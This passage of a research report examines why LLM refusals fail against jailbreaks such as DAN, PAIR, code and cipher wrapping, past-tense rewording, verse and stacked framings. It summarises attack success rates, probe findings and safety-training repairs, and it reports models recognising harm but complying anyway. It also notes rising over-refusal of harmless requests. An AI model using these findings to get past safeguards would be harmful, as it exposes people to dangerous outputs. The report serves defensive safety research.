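Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's internal states reflect harm and refusal at different positions in the prompt. A chat prompt consists of the user's words followed by a few markers that end the user's turn. At the last token of the user's words, the states group by whether the request is harmful, and harmful requests that the model goes on to answer are still grouped with the other harmful ones. At the last marker, the states group by whether the model will refuse.

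Grouping alone doesn't prove that the two signals have different functions, so Zhao and colleagues followed harmless prompts with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", and normally answered "No". Pushing its state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". Since "Certainly" is the opposite of how a refusal starts, the harmfulness direction can't have changed the answer just by making the model more inclined to refuse.

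Attacks differ in how they disturb the two signals. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals for successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Attack | Disguise | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | The model plays a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Another model rewords the request | Suppressed | Present |
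| CodeAttack | The request sits inside program code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN is the clearest case in which a model detects harm and answers anyway. With PAIR and CodeAttack, the model seems not to detect the harm while it reads the prompt. Once it starts answering, both signals return strongly for DAN and PAIR, but too late to stop the reply, and only weakly for CodeAttack. When Chua and colleagues trained Llama so that the two signals rise together, PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. This difference would be expected if CodeAttack leaves little harm signal for the training to use.

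PAIR is puzzling because the model answers even though the refusal signal is present. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that classifiers still rated PAIR prompts as harmful in the last layers of Llama 2 7B. Those readings came from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal more than harm, so both groups may have detected the same refusal signal despite their apparent disagreement. Their results agree better on code, since the classifiers rated prompts from CodeChameleon, another attack that hides requests in code, as safe at every layer.

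In an earlier and broader survey, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that effective attacks usually lowered the harmfulness signal, though a larger drop didn't reliably make an attack more effective. They also calculated the average shift each effective attack caused in the model's state, then subtracted one attack's shift while the model processed another attack. Of the prompts that had worked before, at most 14% on average still did, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random shift. The subtraction worked across Wei and colleagues' two categories, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, so both may produce partly the same change inside the model.

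### What is known about encoded text

Very little of this work covers ciphers. Zhao et al. tested persuasion, templates and added strings of odd tokens. Chua et al. and He et al. came closest to ciphers, with requests wrapped in code. Ball et al. deliberately left out Base64 and ROT13.

Some evidence suggests that a model can represent the plain meaning of encoded text internally. *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Gross, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on tasks with 15 harmless words and ten ciphers, and read each intermediate layer as if it were about to produce the next token. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote "water" as "w4t3r", the plain word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32, and the model swapped the characters only in the last two layers. When the models translated a cipher into English, the whole English word appeared at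 once instead of letter by letter.

If "water" can appear in plain form inside the model, a harmful word presumably can too, and a harmfulness signal could respond to it. But Gross and colleagues analysed only tasks that the models got right, and Gemma 2 9B was an exception, writing words in Base64 without the English word appearing in its layers.

Harm detectors have had mixed success on ciphers. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested detectors that read Llama 3.1's internal states on five ciphers. The detectors rated a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper attributes this to the model being unable to interpret the ciphers. This is plausible, since Llama 3.1 8B got none of 30 tasks right on seven of the ten ciphers that Gross and colleagues tried. If so, the result doesn't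 help explain how refusal fails in models that can read the ciphers.

Results were better with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the model's internal states and detected harm with 86% accuracy in 53 natural languages and 73% in 20 ciphers, including Base64. Inside the model, English sentences were much closer to their translations than to their enciphered versions. The classifier was fairly accurate even on some languages and ciphers in which the model could barely tell a positive sentence from a negative one.

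That last finding could mean that the model detects harm but can't use that information. The classifier could also have learned some encoded strings directly, since a fixed cipher always turns a given word into the same string and the training data included half of the languages and ciphers. Several of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The harm gap is meant to avoid this problem. Verma and colleagues also didn't record whether the model itself would have refused.

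Zhang and colleagues tried to answer the question for look-alike letters but withdrew the result. They fitted a harm direction on plain requests, and it separated disguised versions of those same requests almost perfectly on all four models. Because the requests were the same, the separation could have reflected features of individual requests rather than harm. On new requests, the score dropped to between 0.62 and 0.81, below the score on plain text. Prompt length alone scores 0.65 because the harmful requests are slightly longer, so the lower results may not reflect harm at all. They see the drop as weak evidence of a damaged harm signal, but they don't claim to have shown it.

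*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes removing the weights that two Qwen2.5 models use to produce harmful answers. With Base64 requests, the share of replies above a low threshold for harm fell from 20.9% to 2.0% on the 14-billion-parameter model and from 17.8% to 3.1% on the 32-billion-parameter one. So the models seem to write harmful answers in much the same way whether the request is encoded or plain. The experiment doesn't test whether they detected the harm while reading the Base64.

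According to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), models use the same refusal direction in every language tested, but in many languages their internal states don't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well. As a result, harmful prompts in those languages don't reliably trigger refusal. The same might be true of ciphers, especially since Gross and colleagues found that Llama represents some of them much as it represents rarely used languages.

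### Unrecognised harm or ignored harm

A direct test would need an encoding the model can demonstrably read, harmful and harmless requests of equal length, and separate sets of requests for fitting and testing the directions. It would measure the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's words and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, then compare these signals between the harmful requests the model answered and those it refused.

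| What happens inside | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Effect of raising the harmfulness signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the harm | Low on harmful requests it answers | Low | Refusal returns |
| The model recognises the harm and answers | High on those same requests | Low | Little change |
| The model refuses the format | May differ between harmful and harmless requests | High on both | Not informative |

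The last column matters because a low reading can also mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place. If raising the signal restores refusal, the link from harm to refusal still works and the encoding has broken the step before it. Asking the model whether the encoded prompt could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did with plain prompts, would be a useful cross-check that also works on closed models, though the question might prompt the model to look for harm it would otherwise have missed.

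If a model recognises the harm in an encoded or perturbed prompt but still complies, it needs a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing. If it doesn't recognise the harm, it needs to learn to detect it in that form.

Running the same test on unchanged text split into unusual tokens would give the most direct evidence about the tokenizer's role. Geh and colleagues showed that such splits can weaken refusal, but not how. If the harmfulness signal dropped, the splits would be keeping the model from recognising the harm. If only the refusal signal dropped, the model would still be recognising the harm, and the splits would be disrupting only the step from recognition to refusal.

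## Wider safety training with the tokenizer unchanged

Researchers can also investigate the cause of a failure by fixing it. Suppose a model answers harmful requests written in some unusual form, and its developer adds refusals of such requests to the safety training without changing the tokenizer. If the model then refuses them, the tokenizer was not enough to cause the failure on its own, because it still splits the text into the same tokens.

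The model must also keep answering harmless requests in that form. Otherwise the developer may only have taught it to refuse any request written that way, as seems to have happened with Llama 3.1 and look-alike letters.

When a request uses ordinary words and spelling, the tokenizer splits it into familiar tokens. If a model still fails on such a request, the cause must be something other than unfamiliar tokens.

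### Requests in the past tense

In the past tense, "How do I bake bread?" becomes "How did people bake bread?" A few tokens change, but the new ones are just as common in English.

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if a judge model rated any reply harmful. They then repeated the test with questions about the future. The table shows the results for five of the models they tested.

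| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. The first past-tense version alone succeeded for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o.

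It is harder to say how many of these replies were real safety failures, because a question about how people once did something can be a sincere question about history, and a model may be right to answer it in general terms. The stricter judge, which required specific harmful details, counted far fewer successes. Even by that count, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 65%, although the prompts contained no misspelt words.

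Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons why the past tense worked better than the future, neither of which involves the tokenizer. Safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, which would be a gap in coverage. Or models may have learned that historical questions are usually harmless and apply that too widely.

The attack almost always worked on topics such as hacking and fraud, but less often on harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think requests of the second kind contain more words that trigger a refusal in any tense. This fits the earlier suggestion that some refusals depend on particular words. If so, the tokenizer might matter most on those topics, because splitting one word could remove the trigger.

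They also tried an older attack, which adds a string of odd tokens to the request. By the stricter judge, it succeeded for 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to GPT-4o, while the past-tense attack's success rate rose from 47% to 65%. OpenAI had apparently fixed a known weakness but not one that was still unknown. However, GPT-4o also uses a different tokenizer, so we can't tell from this comparison whether better training or the new tokenizer stopped the odd strings.

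### Adding the past tense to the training

The repair experiment kept the model and tokenizer the same. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 50 of the harmful requests, paired 394 past-tense versions of them with a refusal, and mixed these with ordinary conversations. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this mixture and tested it on the other 50 requests. They also measured how often the trained model refused 100 borderline harmless requests on matching topics.

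| Share of refusals in the added training | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack on requests the model had not seen in training. The tokenizer was therefore not sufficient to cause the failure, although there was little reason to suspect it here. The result is more useful for showing that a gap in safety training can produce failure rates as high as those of many encoding attacks, and that a small amount of the right data can remove them.

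With 2% refusals in the mixture, the attack's success rate fell by 50 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3 points. This looks like a real improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Eliminating the remaining successful attacks raised refusals of harmless requests to 22%. With 30% refusals in the mixture, the model rejected most of the borderline harmless requests, so its perfect score against the attack is much weaker evidence of such an improvement.

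Two controls would make the result more convincing. The first is to test the model on harmless past-tense questions, because it may have learned to refuse questions that begin "How did people". The second is to train another model on the same number of present-tense refusals. If that model also resisted the past-tense attack, the improvement would come from a stronger general tendency to refuse rather than from the use of past-tense examples.

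### Verse and translation

Verse is a larger change of style. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests in verse to 25 models. Hand-written poems got harmful answers 62% of the time on average, and poems that a model had converted from prose got them about 43% of the time. Both kinds succeeded much more often than prose requests, and for some companies' models the rate was above 90%.

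*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) connects these results to Wei and colleagues' account, arguing that safeguards fail to recognise harmful intent outside the plain style of instructions. This reading is reasonable because a poem can use ordinary spelling. But a poem may also hide its request behind a metaphor, so a model might answer because it didn't recognise the harm. The hand-written poems were also curated, which may be why they succeeded more often than the automatic ones. Adding verse to the safety training, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with the past tense, would test the account better than the success rates do.

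Requests in languages with little training data also vary the form without a code, but they are a weaker control because tokenizers often break such languages into many small pieces. The Thai word for "cat", แมว, has three characters and takes nine bytes in UTF-8, compared with three bytes for the English word. The small vocabulary from the start of the report has no Thai merges, so the Thai word would take nine tokens. A model may also have seen little Thai in pretraining and even less in safety training. If it fails to refuse a request in Thai, the reason could be the tokenization, the pretraining or the safety training.

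Translation provides one argument against the tokenizer explanation. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, refusal training generalizes well to other languages and to some encodings, but poorly to the past tense. Translating a request replaces nearly all its tokens, while changing the tense replaces only a few. If unfamiliar tokens were the main cause of failure, translated requests should get past refusal training more often than past-tense ones.

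They suspect that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but have to distinguish past from present. They didn't test this, and the comparison is loose because the evidence on languages comes from other studies with other models. Refusal also fails in many less common languages, as described in the previous section.

### Deliberative alignment

Adding examples one form at a time can't cover codes that someone invents in a prompt. A broader repair is to teach the model the rules behind the refusals, so that it can apply them to requests in any form it understands. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes such a method, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer.

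In this method, OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then adds its safety rules to prompts containing requests and has a model reason about the rules and answer. It filters the results, removes the rules from the prompts, and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn both the rules and how to reason about them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well with another model, which is given the rules.

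In earlier methods, developers used written rules only to decide which example answers were good, and the model never saw the rules. OpenAI attributes many safety failures to the model having to respond without time to think about difficult requests and having to work out the rules from a large number of examples.

OpenAI's main example is a request in ROT13 with an instruction not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, the o1 model decodes the request into plain English and identifies it as asking for help avoiding the police. It then reviews the relevant rule, classifies the prompt as an attempt to trick it, and refuses.

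OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless prompts. It also says the training generalized strongly to safety scenarios unlike those in the training data. The announcement gives no separate figures for codes or languages, and its harmless prompts came from XSTest, an ordinary test set, so the results can't be used to calculate a harm gap for encoded text.

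OpenAI's system card for o1 likewise credits the method with better resistance to known jailbreaks. But as the blogger thezvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment*, people had designed those jailbreaks for models that don't reason about rules. New attacks could target the reasoning.

### Decoding the request or learning the rules

Deliberative alignment could help with encoded requests in two ways. Decoding the request into plain English may trigger refusals that the model already learned for plain English. The training may also have taught the model rules that it applies more widely, whether or not it decodes the request. The ROT13 example involves both, so we can't use it to measure how much each contributes.

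Past-tense requests help to separate the effect of learning the safety rules from the effect of decoding the prompt, because they contain nothing to decode. If learning the rules were enough, o1 should have handled these requests well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got harmful answers to 78% of their past-tense requests from o1-preview, compared with 88% from GPT-4o. A stricter judge put the rates at 50% and 65%, while a third, rule-based judge gave o1-preview the higher rate. Any improvement was therefore fairly small, though o1's answers were often less specific and less useful to an attacker.

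Summaries of o1's reasoning suggest that it often recognised that the request might be harmful but answered anyway because the question was about history. By the distinction drawn in the previous section, this looks like a failure to refuse after recognising harm. Time to reason gave the model a chance to find an excuse for answering as well as the rule it should have applied.

The o1 results also reflect a separate filter, which blocked an average of 78% of direct requests and 27% of past-tense ones before the model could answer. It is therefore hard to judge how much of the refusal came from the model. The filter had a similar weakness to past-tense requests.

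Some evidence suggests models can improve on unfamiliar attacks without examples of each one. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers from models with ordinary refusal training and selected the best. Safety improved significantly as the number of answers grew, roughly the reverse of the Best-of-N attack. They conclude that the models already know enough about safety, but refusal training doesn't reliably bring out that knowledge on unfamiliar input. Reasoning might bring it out more often.

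The language a model reasons in may also affect how well safety training carries over. A small project described in BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that reasons in the user's language. Safety training with English reasoning did not reliably protect the model in other languages unless the training also included translated reasoning. A model that reasons in Thai doesn't first translate a Thai request into English, so it may never produce a version of the request in the language in which it learned to refuse. This fits the idea that safety training carries over largely because the model decodes requests into a familiar form, but one project on a very small model is weak evidence.

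Decoding isn't always enough, either. An outside test of o1 in *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found the model safer overall but still vulnerable, especially to attacks that encode a request mathematically. o1 may have solved the mathematics without restating the request in plain words, or it may have restated the request and still treated it as an exercise. The overall finding doesn't show which happened.

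A cleaner experiment would use one reasoning model, a cipher it can read, and matched harmful and harmless requests. Some copies of the model would get safety training that teaches the rules, while others would be trained only on ordinary refusals in plain English. Researchers would measure the harm gap in each copy with and without a step where the model writes out the decoded request. If that step restored the gap in the copies trained only on refusals, decoding alone would be enough. If it helped only the copies trained on the rules, the broader training would explain the improvement.

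It would also help to know whether the model has to write out the decoded text. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues ask whether a model can keep the benefits of safety reasoning without writing the reasoning out, because visible reasoning can leak harmful information and show attackers how the safeguards work. Running such a model on ciphers would test whether it can decode and judge a request internally.

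More recent hosted models often seem to decode an encoded request but not carry it out. In *RoguePrompt* (2026), Tafreshian and Dhake report that three of them usually decoded plain Base64 but carried out only about 17% of 313 harmful requests, even with three attempts at each. Successful safety training on Base64 could explain this, but so could a tendency to refuse anything in Base64, and the two can't be distinguished without harmless requests for comparison.

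### Combinations of attacks

Training that covers each form separately may not cover combinations of them. Ten forms make 45 possible pairs and 120 sets of three, and Wei and colleagues expected the number of usable combinations to grow as models improve.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, using combinations of three ways of framing a request. These included an expert role and a demand that the model rate its own answer. None involved a code or altered spelling. One framing on its own succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three together 71.4%.

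The result is less precise than a test of 70 prompts would suggest. The prompts cover seven categories of harm, and the percentages match the number of categories in which an attack worked, one of seven and five of seven. One pair of framings worked as well as all three together. The results include only one framing used alone, so they don't show that the model could resist each of the other two alone.

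Shida and colleagues attribute this to mismatched generalization, because the model had learned to handle each framing but not the combination. They also argue that doing several tasks at once uses up the reasoning the model needs to judge safety, which resembles the overload explanation for invented ciphers. The two explanations imply different repairs. Training on some combinations and testing on others would show whether missing examples caused the failure. Giving the model more time to reason, with no new training, would test for overload.

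Either way, the model failed even with ordinary tokens, so a new tokenizer would probably not have prevented this. These results don't show whether the same happens when someone combines codes with other framings.

### Could training compensate for the tokenizer?

Even if wider safety training fixes the failure with the tokenizer unchanged, the tokenizer may still have helped cause it. The extra training may have compensated for the tokenizer's effect.

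Suppose a token-based model needs 300 misspelt safety examples before it reliably refuses misspelt requests, and a byte-level model needs only 100. The tokenizer then triples the amount of data required, but even the byte-level model needs some. A developer who adds 1,000 examples to each will repair both and may wrongly conclude that the tokenizer is irrelevant. One who adds 200 will repair only the byte-level model and may wrongly conclude that the tokenizer was the whole problem.

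The objection is weak for the past tense and for Shida and colleagues' framings, both of which use ordinary tokens, but it matters much more for random spelling changes. Bao and colleagues' reading tests showed that extra training can hide most of the difference between tokens and bytes without removing all of it. In Tülu 3, more training likewise widened the harm gap for look-alike letters, but the gap remained much smaller than in plain text.

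Converting unusual tokenizations back to the canonical one restores the usual refusals without new safety data. By the same reasoning, the gap in the safety data wasn't sufficient to cause that failure either. The failure may have required both the gap and the unusual tokenization.

To measure the tokenizer's share, researchers would have to add safety examples in small steps, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with their different mixtures, and compare matched token-based and byte-level models. The number of examples each model needs to reach the same harm gap would show how much extra safety training the tokenizer makes necessary. If both needed about the same number, the objection would be much weaker for that attack.

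A failed repair would be harder to interpret, because the extra training can itself make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes how three open models became less safe after being trained to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini on about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts. Someone who saw only that the models still failed in other languages might blame their tokenizers, when the training method was at fault.
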